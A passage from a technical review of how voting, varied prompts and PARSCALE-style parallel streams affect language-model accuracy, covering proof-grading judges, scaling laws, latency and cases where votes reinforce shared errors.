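However, finding an error with at least one prompt is a form of coverage, and some of these prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search on the same 200 proofs to find a set of prompts and a voting rule with high balanced accuracy. They then tested the best candidates on 400 more proofs and kept the one that performed best.

The resulting system makes 12 calls with eight prompts. A general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised prompts run once each. The specialised prompts include one that checks each step in order, one that checks whether the conditions of every theorem hold, and one that compares what the proof establishes with what the problem requires. The system accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

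With this system, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench, a set of proofs, rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. (This is a gain of 9.7 points, but the paper's summary gives the largest gain as 9.1.) The share of proofs that received the same verdict in all three runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The baseline was a single call with the best of three published prompts, so these gains combine the effects of more votes, better prompts and more varied prompts.

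Two more comparisons help separate these effects. In one, Naik and colleagues merged the prompts into one long prompt and ran it once. It did about as well as the ordinary prompt, so showing the model all the criteria was not enough to produce the gain. Because it used only one call, this comparison did not test whether repeated calls alone would produce it.

The equal-budget comparison repeated the best single prompt 12 times. Naik and colleagues chose the acceptance threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results, which gave repetition an advantage. Averaged over three sets of proofs, the varied prompts still had higher balanced accuracy and more repeatable verdicts with both models tested, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in a graph.

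The varied prompts had another advantage because they came from a search on labelled proofs. An invented example shows why this matters. On each call, a general prompt accepts 95% of correct proofs and 80% of flawed ones, while a specialised prompt accepts 80% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones. If these probabilities are the same for every proof, 12 calls give the following results at the best threshold for each system.

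| Prompts | Votes needed to accept | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 12 times | 11 | 88.2% | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| General 6 times, specialised 6 times | 9 | 95.2% | 90.3% | 92.7% |
| Specialised 12 times | 7 | 98.1% | 96.1% | 97.1% |

The mixture beats the repeated general prompt by 12 points, but only because half its calls use a better prompt. Repeating that better prompt works best. Naik and colleagues do not say clearly whether the "best-performing single prompt" in their comparison could be a tuned prompt or had to be one of the three published ones. Repeating each tuned prompt 12 times would show how much of the gain comes from variety.

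Variety has a more direct effect on how repeatable the verdicts are. Suppose each of 12 calls accepts a proof with probability 2/3. The number of favourable votes averages 8 but varies from run to run, and the system accepts the proof about 63% of the time. If instead eight prompts always accept it and four always reject it, there are 8 favourable votes every time. More generally, if pᵢ is the probability that call i accepts the proof and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, the variance of the number of favourable votes is:

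Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Np̄(1 − p̄) − Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Differences between the prompts therefore make the count steadier for a given average. The steadier verdict may still be wrong.

The tuned prompts seem to work beyond the proofs and model used to find them. The search used only GPT-OSS-120B and the 200 proofs from one of the three test sets, but the system also improved results on the other two sets and with three other open models.

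### Rephrased questions and other unequal comparisons

Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, compared a vote over three rephrasings ("interpretations") of a yes-or-no question with a vote over three models. GPT-3.5 wrote the rephrasings, and several GPT and Llama models answered them. The experiment never repeated the same prompt, so it cannot show whether rephrasing is better than resampling.

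The table gives the results for GPT-4. BoolQ has general factual questions, StrategyQA has questions that require several facts, and PubMedQA has questions about medical research. The last column gives the results of a vote among GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 on a single interpretation.

| Benchmark | Original question, one answer | Each interpretation alone | Vote over interpretations | Vote over models |
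|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4% | 79.6%, 71.3%, 69.8% | 77.9% | 77.3% |
| StrategyQA | 74.9% | 70.6%, 62.6%, 65.7% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| PubMedQA | 68.5% | 77.8%, 77.3%, 79.1% | 81.8% | 92.8% |

On BoolQ and StrategyQA, a single answer to the original question was more accurate than a vote over three interpretations, even though the vote used more calls. GPT-4 answered the rephrased questions less accurately, and voting recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On PubMedQA, each interpretation gave higher accuracy than the original question, and the vote was more accurate than any of the three.

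Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the question works better than varying the model, especially for Llama. But some of the Llama figures cannot be right as reported. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 answered 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% of the questions correctly under the three interpretations, yet the vote over them scored 53.8%. A vote that returns one of the three answers can be right only when at least one of them is right, which is possible on at most 23.8% of the questions, the sum of the three accuracies. The scoring must have treated votes and single answers differently, perhaps when a response contained no clear yes or no.

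Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases more carefully. They used two models to filter out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the sampled paraphrases meant exactly the same as the original. They then tested 13 models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding.

They compared a vote over all the wordings with one answer to the original, so this was not an equal-budget test either. Even with more calls, the vote was less accurate on school arithmetic for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 94.0% on the original wording, 89.7% on average over all wordings, and 93.6% with the vote, so voting recovered most but not all of the accuracy lost to paraphrasing. Models may have seen the published wording in training, in which case a user's own question would not have the same advantage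 over its paraphrases.

Other systems vary the whole method of reasoning. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) combines a debate between two copies of a model, a planning procedure, a search over eight candidate answers and an ordinary chain of reasoning. A model then chooses or composes the final answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 49.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, while ordinary votes over 8 and 16 samples scored 46.2% and 46.0%. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, it scored 78.3%, slightly below the 16-sample vote's 80.0%.

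The methods compared differed in the number of calls and in how they selected an answer. The selection method alone may account for much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. The search component, which drew eight candidates and had a model judge them, scored 48.4% by itself. Its lead over the eight-sample vote was more than half of the full system's lead, although the search may also have used a better prompt.

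### Gains in coverage that a vote does not keep

Varied prompts have a clearer advantage when a reliable verifier selects the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove a result for best-of-N that assumes a question's chance of failure varies by some minimum amount from prompt to prompt. It also assumes that no varied prompt, used alone for all N samples, fails more than 1 + ε times as often as the original prompt.

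Let F_same(N) be the share of questions on which N samples from the original prompt contain no right answer, and let F_varied(N) be the same share when each sample uses a randomly chosen prompt. Then:

F_varied(N) ≤ [F_same(N) − F_same(∞)] / (1 + C) + F_varied(∞)

C grows at least in proportion to N. It is larger when the prompts' chances of failure differ more, and smaller when ε is large. The theorem also states that F_varied(∞) is no greater than F_same(∞). Under these conditions, varied prompts reduce failures faster as N grows and may solve some questions that the original prompt never would.

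Mixing prompts can reduce the chance that every sample fails, even when neither prompt is better overall. Suppose samples from prompt A fail 90% of the time on question 1 and samples from prompt B fail 50% of the time, with the rates reversed on question 2. If all ten samples come from the same prompt, the chance that they all fail is 34.9% on that prompt's harder question and 0.1% on its easier one, an average of 17.5%. If each sample uses A or B at random, it fails 70% of the time on both questions, and the chance that all ten fail is only 2.8%.

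The experiments sampled 100 solutions per problem with every method. With one prompt repeated, GPT-4o-mini solved 82.1% of the programming problems in the MBPP benchmark at least once. Varying the instructions on how to approach the problem raised this coverage to 89.9%. Giving the model different roles, such as mentor or optimiser, raised it only to 82.6%, and adding lines from the nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* lowered it to 81.6%.

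Raising the temperature may not always provide all the variety a model can use. On another programming benchmark, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared temperatures from 0 to 1.4. The best coverage with varied instructions was 2.6% higher than the best coverage with the original prompt at any temperature. This result concerns coverage, not voting.

The prompts also had to be relevant. In a test with 40 solutions per problem, ideas related to the question gave the highest coverage. Unrelated ideas, such as flavours for baking recipes, did not help, and neither did repeating the question word for word. Relevant ideas from four different models worked better than ideas from GPT-4o-mini alone, raising its coverage on a benchmark of academic questions from 78.5% to 87.0%. Some of that gain came from the other models, and the budget of 100 did not include the calls that produced the ideas.

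A vote may not benefit from the same increase in coverage. If a new instruction gives the model a 5% chance of solving a problem it otherwise never solves, a hundred samples will include a right answer 99.4% of the time, but that answer will get only about five votes and will usually lose. Neither condition in the theorem requires the right answer to become more frequent relative to the most common wrong one. This fits the results of Wang, Chen and colleagues, who found no consistent gain when they used a vote.

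### What could explain the different results

The contrast between the proof judges and the olympiad solver may come partly from the kind of answer each gives. When a judge can only accept or reject, a bias towards acceptance can decide many verdicts, and a prompt that corrects the bias can change them. When an olympiad problem has a numerical answer, the wrong votes may already be spread over many different numbers, so spreading them further will change few results.

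However, varied prompts do not always help when there are only two possible answers. The WinoGrande templates introduced a bias on questions with two options, and rephrasing lowered GPT-4's accuracy on two of the three sets of yes-or-no questions. By contrast, the search had selected the proof prompts to correct a known bias.

Selecting the prompts may matter more than varying them. Nitarach wrote the olympiad strategies by hand and mixed them without first dropping the weaker ones, while the proof prompts went through two searches and a further test on labelled data. The results of Hu and colleagues fit this explanation. Their seven untested instructions gained less than one point over repetition, and they reported larger gains after selecting prompts for both accuracy and variety. But a search can also find a single prompt worth repeating, so a fair comparison must allow as much tuning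 for the repeated prompt as for the varied ones.

Weak prompts can cancel the benefit of varying them. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites earlier research on combining classifiers, which found that maximising diversity alone need not improve performance. In *Diversity Combining*, giving more weight to the more accurate prompt templates raised voting accuracy by 4.4 points in the seven combinations of model and benchmark where the templates' accuracies differed most, and by 1.1 points in the others. These figures are optimistic because the experiment used the same questions to set the weights and measure the gain, but the pattern still suggests that an equal vote gave weak templates too much influence.

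An experiment could separate these explanations by tuning a set of prompts, repeating each one N times, and comparing the results with a mixture of the same prompts over N calls. It would need both two-answer and open-answer questions, and enough runs to distinguish a small effect from chance. Given the variation that Nitarach measured on 50 problems, it would take about 45 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one problem.

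## Training experiments: learned prompt variants inside the model (PARSCALE)

Hand-written prompt variants added little to a vote in most equal-budget tests, partly because weak prompts counted as much as good ones. A model can instead learn the variants during training. PARSCALE, short for parallel scaling, adds a different learned prefix to each of several copies of an input, runs the copies through one model, and merges the results into a single next-token prediction. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (Chen, Hui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and tested it with up to eight copies, called streams.

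### How the streams work

PARSCALE changes the part of the model that looks back at earlier text. In every layer, a language model of the usual kind stores two lists of numbers for each token it has read. Later tokens use the first list, the key, to judge how relevant the token is, and take information from the second, the value. Together these lists form the key-value cache. To produce one token with P streams, the model works as follows:

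1. It makes P copies of the text so far.
2. In every layer, it places 48 learned key-value pairs ahead of each copy. They act like 48 extra tokens that correspond to no words, and they differ from stream to stream.
3. It processes all the copies in parallel with the same weights.
4. A small network reads the P outputs and gives each stream a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
5. The model adds up the weighted outputs, predicts one token from the sum, and appends that token to every copy.

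Two streams add only about 2.4 million parameters to the smallest model, which has 536 million. A third of the added parameters are in the prefixes and the rest are in the weighting network. The parameter counts show that this network takes as input the output of the last layer, before the model turns it into token probabilities.

Early in training, the network tended to give almost all the weight to a few streams, and the prefixes of the others then stopped learning. Chen and colleagues therefore reserved a tenth of the total weight and divided it equally among the streams, so with eight streams each always gets at least 1.25%.

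A vote lets each sample follow its own chain of reasoning and compares only the final answers. PARSCALE merges its streams at every token, so there is only one chain. If it goes wrong, every stream has to continue from the mistake. But the method needs no answer extraction, and it works on outputs such as summaries, where a program can't count matching answers. The streams involve no random draws of their own, so two streams with the same prefix would give identical outputs, and PARSCALE has no equivalent of resampling one prompt.

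Unlike voting, which can be applied to an existing model as is, PARSCALE requires training. The version that takes the least compute to train keeps the main weights frozen and updates only the prefixes and the weighting network.

Chen and colleagues compared several designs on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which they trained on Python code. They measured the loss, where lower is better. The loss is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

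| Streams | What differs between streams | How the model merges them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 1.1518 |
| 2 | prefixes of 48 pairs | learned weights | 1.1276 |
| 2 | prefixes of 96 pairs | learned weights | 1.1278 |
| 2 | small changes to the model's weights | learned weights | 1.1281 |
| 2 | prefixes of 48 pairs | equal weights | 1.1288 |
| 4 | prefixes of 48 pairs | learned weights | 1.1145 |
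| 8 | prefixes of 48 pairs | learned weights | 1.1019 |

The number of streams mattered much more than how they differed. Weighting the streams equally kept 95% of the gain from the second stream, so the weighting network contributed little. With hand-written prompts, the choice of prompts and their weights made a large difference. A likely reason is that PARSCALE trains the model and its prefixes together, which can improve a weak stream, while hand-written prompts stay fixed.

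### The origin in classifier-free guidance

The idea came from image generation. Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans described in 2022. The generator processes the input x twice, once in full and once in a degraded version x′, for example without the text description of the picture. It then moves the result away from the degraded one:

g(x) = f(x) + w[f(x) − f(x′)]

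Here f is the model's output and w, a positive number, sets how far to move. The degraded input contains nothing that the full input lacks, yet g often gives better pictures than f. Chen and colleagues asked why training does not teach f to do what g does, given that both have the same parameters. Their hypothesis was that g works better because it uses twice the computation. They generalised the formula to P versions of the input:

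g(x) = w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + … + w_P f(x_P)

Guidance is the case with two versions and weights of 1 + w and −w. PARSCALE as implemented excludes this case because its weights are always positive, so it averages the streams and never subtracts one from another. The experiments therefore show what extra streams do for a language model, but not why guidance works in image generators.

### Correlated errors and the loss

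To predict the benefit of more streams, Chen and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula for the loss of a model with N parameters:

loss = (A/N)^α + E

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The first term is the model's own error, which falls as N grows. A and α are constants that researchers fit to data.

The derivation assumes that every stream on its own follows this law and that the model averages the streams' probabilities with equal weights. Let Δpᵢ be the relative error of stream i, meaning the difference between its probability for a token and the true probability, divided by the true probability. For small errors, the first term of the law is about half the average of Δpᵢ². The relative error of the averaged prediction is the average of the P relative errors. Squaring that average gives P squared errors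 and P(P − 1) products of errors from two different streams. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two streams, the result is:

loss = (A/N)^α × [1 + (P − 1)ρ]/P + E

The factor in brackets is familiar from the effective number of votes, but ρ now describes errors in token probabilities and not wrong final answers. Proposition 1 in the paper expresses the same result as an increase in the number of parameters:

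loss = (A / (N × P^(1/α) × D))^α + E, where D = [(P − 1)ρ + 1]^(−1/α)

Chen and colleagues call D the diversity. If all the streams make identical errors, ρ is 1 and the extra streams don't improve the model. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the model's own error falls in proportion to 1/P. Because α is small, about 0.19 for code, eight independent streams would match a model with about 59,000 times as many parameters. No experiment has come close to that gain, and the assumption of small errors would probably fail before one did, since a model can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about a rare token.

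### The fitted law

The theory does not say how large ρ is, so Chen and colleagues measured the loss directly. They trained 24 models on Python code and another 24 on the Pile, a collection of general text. The models had six sizes, from 0.5 to 4.4 billion parameters, and one, two, four or eight streams, and each one trained on 42 billion tokens. The results fitted this formula, with natural logarithms:

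loss = (A / (N(k log P + 1)))^α + E

For code, k is 0.39 and α is 0.189. For general text, k is 0.33 and α is 0.196. Using P streams multiplies the effective number of parameters by k log P + 1. With eight streams on code, this factor is 0.393 × 2.079 + 1, or about 1.82.

Setting this factor equal to the one in Proposition 1 gives the correlation that the fit implies. If m is the factor, then:

ρ = (P/m^α − 1)/(P − 1)

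For eight streams on code, m^α is 1.82^0.189, or 1.12. Dividing 8 by 1.12 gives 7.14, and (7.14 − 1)/7 is 0.88.

| Streams | Parameter factor, code | Implied correlation, code | Parameter factor, general text | Implied correlation, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.89 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.82 | 0.88 | 1.70 | 0.89 |

A correlation of about 0.9 means that the streams share most of their errors. Averaging cancels only the part that differs, so eight streams remove about 11% of the model's own error on code, as much as about 1.12 independent streams would. Using 1.8 times as many parameters gives the same reduction, since even doubling the parameters removes only about 12% of that error.

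These correlations are inferred from the losses, not measured by comparing the streams' predictions. They also depend on the assumption that each stream alone would do as well as an ordinary model. Training rewards only the merged prediction, so single streams may do worse. If they do, their errors would have to be less correlated to produce the same loss.

The table also shows that the logarithmic law requires the correlation to fall as the number of streams grows. Chen and colleagues also tried a version with a constant correlation, estimated at 0.892 for code and 0.899 for general text. It fitted slightly worse, and the average fall in loss on code with each doubling of the number of streams, taken over the six model sizes, shows why.

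| Change in streams | Measured fall in loss | Logarithmic law | Constant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

If the correlation were constant, going from four streams to eight should have produced only half the observed gain. A constant correlation would also limit the benefit on code to that of about 1.9 times the parameters, however many streams were added, whereas the logarithmic law has no ceiling. For the logarithmic law to hold at 64 streams, the correlation would have to fall to 0.83. Chen and colleagues tested no more than eight streams, and they list as open questions why the law is logarithmic and whether there is a ceiling.

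The table's gain from one stream to two may overstate the value of a second stream. The one-stream models had no learned prefix, so some of the gain could come from having prefixes at all. Testing a one-stream model with a prefix would have separated the two effects.

### Benchmark results

These models' benchmark scores mostly agree with the law. On six tests of general knowledge and common sense, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7% with eight streams, close to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's 55.2% with one stream. The law predicts that the smaller model with eight streams should match a one-stream model of about 2.7 billion parameters.

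On code, the gain looks larger than the scaling law predicts. With eight streams, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 39.1% on two programming benchmarks and their stricter versions, almost the same as the 39.2% of a 4.4-billion-parameter model with one stream. The law predicts that eight streams would make it comparable to a model of about 2.9 billion parameters. The losses support this prediction, since the eight-stream model's loss of 1.038 lies between the 1.045 of the 2.8-billion-parameter model and the 1.021 of the 4.4-billion-parameter one. The average score is a less precise measure. It combines greedy accuracy with coverage over ten samples, and on HumanEval, one of the two benchmarks, the 1.6-billion-parameter model's greedy accuracy was 18.3% with either one stream or eight.

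Because k was higher for code than for general text, Chen and colleagues conjecture that parameters mainly help a model remember facts and that computation mainly helps it reason. The evidence is weak, because it comes from only two collections of text, which differ in many other ways.

Training with eight streams from the start takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training. To avoid most of this extra computation, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens in the ordinary way and added the streams only for a final 20 billion tokens. *Parallel Scaling Laws for Language Models*, a short review by the research team at the chip company Graphcore, describes this as an overhead of 2%, but that figure is the share of tokens. Each of the final tokens takes eight times as much computation with eight streams, so total computation rises by about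 14% compared with using one stream throughout.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after this training. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Benchmark | 1 stream | 2 streams | 4 streams | 8 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K with chain of thought | 35.9 | 35.6 | 40.8 | 43.7 |
| MATH | 12.0 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
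| MMLU | 28.5 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| Average of eight coding scores | 45.6 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 49.9 |

All four models saw the same data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the streams and their extra computation. MMLU has four options per question, so the one-stream model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The 6.6-point rise in the MMLU score is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra computation does little to improve knowledge, although MMLU also contains questions that require reasoning.

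On HumanEval, the streams raised greedy accuracy from 26.8% to 28.7% and coverage over ten samples from 44.5% to 50.6%. Voting cannot raise coverage, but PARSCALE changes how likely the model is to give each answer, so it could in principle make a right answer the most common one where it was not before.

After further training to follow instructions, eight streams still raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.1% on GSM8K and from 54.1% to 59.5% on a test of instruction-following. But the gains did not make up for differences in training data. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary model that the same company trained on 18 trillion tokens, scored 61.7% on GSM8K, compared with 38.4% for the eight-stream model before instruction training.

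Extra streams may also help when training data are scarce. Chen and colleagues trained two models repeatedly on the same small collection of web text. One had 3 billion parameters and two streams, and the other was an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters. In the fifth pass, both began to overfit, getting better at the training text and worse at new text. The smaller model worsened less on new text and ended up with the same loss there as the larger one.

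### Adding streams to an existing model

Chen and colleagues also added streams to Qwen2.5-3B, a model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. In one experiment, they continued to train the whole model on code or general text, and more streams again gave a lower loss. In another, they froze the original weights and trained only the prefixes and the weighting network on Python code. This also improved code generation, though the paper gives these results only in a graph.

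The frozen version is the closest to the prompt variants of earlier experiments, because the model stays the same and only what comes before the question changes. It also lets an operator keep one set of weights in memory and change the number of streams, using eight when few people are waiting and one when many are. A single tuned prefix can improve a model by itself, so the gain from using more streams should be measured against one prefix trained on the same code. Comparing two streams with eight avoids this problem.

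*BatchParScale* (Raaschou-jensen, Kaya and Elliott, 2026) independently tested PARSCALE as a baseline for its own design. The researchers added PARSCALE to Qwen3-0.6B with small trainable changes to the weights and trained on 100 million tokens of educational web text. The loss on new text was 2.912 with four streams and 3.121 with the same kind of training and one stream. This result, from a different model, supports the original finding.

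In their other test, which is harder to interpret, they trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss was 1.711 for an ordinary model, 1.023 for PARSCALE with four streams and 1.268 with eight. In the original experiments, eight streams always gave a lower loss than four. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues suspect that their eight-stream model came to rely on only a few streams, even though they used the same safeguard as Chen and colleagues.

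The comparison with the ordinary model is also doubtful. Four streams cut its loss by 40%, while the smallest models of Chen and colleagues improved by about 3%. Such a large difference suggests that the runs differed in more than the number of streams. The eight-stream result is still a reason not to assume that training will make use of every stream.

### Streams that exchange information

In PARSCALE, the streams do not interact until the end of each forward pass. BatchParScale lets them read from each other during the pass, but only at a few positions, because full access would take too many computing resources. In one version the positions are evenly spaced, and in another the model learns to choose them. On TinyStories, this lowered the loss from PARSCALE's 1.023 to between 1.008 and 1.014. With Qwen3-0.6B, the loss fell from 2.912 to 2.853.

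Despite the lower loss, the streams failed to pass facts to each other in two tests. In one, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues hid a code in one of four streams and asked the others to pick it out of ten options. After training on web text, the streams without the code were right 9% to 11% of the time, about the 10% expected from guessing. The ordinary Qwen3 model solved the task perfectly when the code and the question were in the same text. The streams also scored close to chance on the other test, which required combining facts from two streams. Very small models trained directly on a similar task often learned to pass on the code, so the failure may come from the training rather than the design.

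Another way to make streams less alike is to give them different information. *Video Parallel Scaling* (2025) gives each stream a different subset of a video's frames when a model answers questions about the video. The model merges the streams' predictions at every token, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to streams whose predictions are more concentrated on a few tokens. *ParVL* (2026) applies internal streams to models that take both images and text, where a developer also has to decide how to divide the extra computation between the image-processing and language-processing parts.

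### Memory and latency

Chen and colleagues argue that adding streams can improve a model that serves one user at a time without slowing it much. To produce a token, the processor has to load all the model's weights from memory. With a single request, loading takes most of the time because the processor does little arithmetic with each weight. Extra streams use the same weights while they are loaded, so the added arithmetic increases the wait only slightly.

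The PARSCALE experiments compared the 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams to a larger one-stream model with the same loss. At a batch size of 1 (one request at a time), using the larger model increased memory use by 22 times as much as adding the streams did, and latency by 6 times as much. For example, if the larger model needed 2.2 gigabytes more than the original one-stream 1.6-billion-parameter model, the streams would need 0.1 gigabytes more.

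The advantage shrinks as the processor handles more requests at once. Ordinary requests can also share the loading of weights, so a large batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy, and each extra stream adds time. If arithmetic were the only limit, eight streams would take about eight times as long as one, while a model with 1.8 times the parameters would take about 1.8 times as long. The larger model would then achieve the same loss in less than a quarter of the time eight streams need. Chen and colleagues found that streams were still more efficient than a larger model at a batch size of 8, the largest they tested, and recommend them mainly for phones, cars and robots.

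Long texts also reduce the advantage because each stream has its own key-value cache, as Graphcore points out. The reported figures are averages over inputs and outputs of at most 512 tokens each. In a model of the same shape with 16-bit numbers, the caches of eight streams would take up about 0.2 gigabytes after 1,000 tokens and 7 gigabytes after 32,000, more than twice as much as the weights.

*Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), from ByteDance, makes the same criticism and proposes a different way to reuse weights. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, which normally multiplies the waiting time. The ByteDance design runs the second pass for one token at the same time as the first pass for the next. Later passes also use the first pass's cache, plus a small cache of their own for the latest 64 tokens. The table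 shows the time per token, in milliseconds, after a 5,000-token input.

| Design | Batch size 4 | Batch size 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Two passes, one after the other | 9.4 | 21.4 |
| Two passes at once, two full caches | 5.9 | 16.4 |
| Two passes at once, mostly shared cache | 4.9 | 11.3 |

The design with two full caches is closest to PARSCALE with two streams, since it stores as much and does about the same amount of arithmetic. It takes 23% longer at the smaller batch size and 50% longer at the larger one. Sharing the cache removes nearly all of this extra time, so most of the delay came from reading the second cache rather than from the arithmetic. These measurements come from a different architecture, so they only suggest how PARSCALE would behave.

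The looped design also raised a model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 34.7% to 39.7% with two passes and 40.8% with three. The main experiments compare it with ordinary and looped models, not with PARSCALE, so they don't show which method gains more from the same computation. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) later reconstructed the ByteDance design and traced a loss of quality to the way it carries results from one token to the next. It also notes that training still has to perform every pass, so the design shortens users' wait but doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. PARSCALE has the same limitation.

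### The missing comparison with voting

None of this shows whether PARSCALE is better than a vote that uses the same amount of computation. The closest test in the paper uses beam search, an older method that keeps the S most probable partial texts at every step and returns the most probable complete one. Chen and colleagues applied it to the one-stream version of their 1.8-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

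| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K with chain of thought | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream, no search | 28.7 | 35.9 | 12.0 |
| Beam search, S = 2 | 29.3 | 37.8 | 13.6 |
| PARSCALE, 2 streams | 32.6 | 35.6 | 13.0 |
| Beam search, S = 4 | 27.7 | 37.8 | 12.5 |
| PARSCALE, 4 streams | 34.7 | 40.8 | 14.5 |
| Beam search, S = 8 | 22.5 | 30.1 | 10.0 |
| PARSCALE, 8 streams | 38.4 | 43.7 | 16.4 |

Beam search did better than PARSCALE on two of the three tests with two parallel texts, but with eight it did worse than no search at all. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model without a strong verifier has difficulty choosing the right result from several samples, so parallel computation has to be part of training.

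The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. Beam search looks for the single most probable text, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, favouring more probable texts also made PaLM's votes less accurate. The failure of beam search is therefore compatible with the gains that PaLM and many later models made from plain voting without a verifier.

PARSCALE also saves memory and time relative to a larger model, not relative to a vote. Eight samples can run in parallel and share the loading of the weights, just as eight streams do. They need at most eight key-value caches, and less memory in total if they share the cache for the question.

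A direct test would sample eight chains of thought for each GSM8K problem from the one-stream model and take the majority answer. To match eight streams, the vote would have to reach 43.7% accuracy, 7.8 points above greedy decoding. Among the older models that Wang and colleagues tested on this benchmark, UL2 gained less than that and LaMDA gained more, so voting might or might not match eight streams. The same budget would also allow a vote over four samples from a two-stream model, which would show whether the two methods correct different mistakes. The results may also differ for models larger than those in the PARSCALE experiments, which all had fewer than 5 billion parameters.

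## Studies of failure: when the vote strengthens a shared error

The losses in the PARSCALE experiments imply that even streams with separately learned prefixes mostly make the same errors. Samples in ordinary votes also share errors, and several studies deliberately test for this. They give models unfamiliar tasks, examine questions that most models get wrong, or resample questions that a model has already failed. Questions chosen this way can show how a vote fails, but not how often it fails in general use.

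### A fall from 76% to 32%

In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) had language models mark algebra solutions. Each item contained a linear equation, such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, and a worked solution. The model had to judge whether the final answer was right and whether every step was valid. It also had to give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none.

One test set contains 1,080 solutions that take the usual route. Another contains 1,080 that take a detour, for example by doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 before solving for x. A detour is valid if every step is valid. In each set, a third of the solutions are correct throughout, a third contain an error that leads to a wrong answer, and a third contain an invalid step but still reach the right answer.

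With one response per item, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly for 97.69% of the usual solutions and 76.30% of those with detours. With a vote over seven responses, its accuracy on solutions with detours fell to 32.04%. Mazdarani and Toxtli suggest that extra samples can make a wrong judgement more stable.

Voting alone cannot explain such a large fall. If single samples are right 76.3% of the time, a majority vote over samples from the same distribution is right at least 52.6% of the time (2 × 0.763 − 1). With only seven votes, the error rate can grow by a factor of at most about 1.25, which leaves an accuracy of at least 70%. A seven-vote accuracy of 32% requires a single-sample accuracy of 46% or less, so at least 30 of the 44 lost points must come from something else that changed between the two tests.

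The 76.30% comes from deterministic decoding, while the vote used samples at a temperature of 0.3. Mazdarani and Toxtli do not report the accuracy of a single sample at that temperature, so readers cannot separate the effect of voting from the effect of sampling. Formatting may also have contributed to the difference, because the models had to reply in a strict data format and the scoring counted malformed replies as wrong. The paper does not report how many replies were malformed in either test.

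Two other results suggest a fault in the voting run:

- On correct solutions with detours, the GPT-OSS vote returned −1, meaning no wrong step, for 95.83%, but it judged only 18.61% of the same solutions valid. By the benchmark's definition, a solution without a wrong step is valid. The two results conflict for at least 77% of these solutions.
- On usual solutions with an invalid step but a right final answer, Phi-4-Reasoning judged the final answer correctly 99.44% of the time with one response and 6.94% of the time with the vote. If both used the same distribution, seven votes could not have scored below 99.3%.

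A program that filled in "no" and −1 for missing fields would produce some of this pattern, but the paper does not describe such a rule, and the cause is unknown.

In their single deterministic responses, the models systematically rejected most correct solutions that took detours. GPT-OSS accepted 98.33% of the correct solutions that took the usual route, but only 24.44% of those with detours. Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate fell from 93.89% to 16.11%, and Phi-4-Reasoning's from 92.22% to 14.72%. Voting would not be expected to fix such a consistent error, and with it the three models accepted between 12% and 19% of the correct solutions with detours.

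Training on worked explanations that included detours helped more, and GPT-OSS then accepted 94.72% of correct solutions with detours. But it also became more lenient towards some flawed solutions. When a solution had a detour, an invalid step and a correct final answer, the model's accuracy in judging the steps fell from 72.00% to 56.67%.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models shared wrong answers so often that their vote did worse than the best single model, even though different models should have less in common than repeated samples from one model. Impossible questions cannot explain this loss, because only 5 of the 305 multiple-choice questions were missed by every model. All 15 models answered 95 questions correctly, and on the other 205 some models were right and others were wrong.

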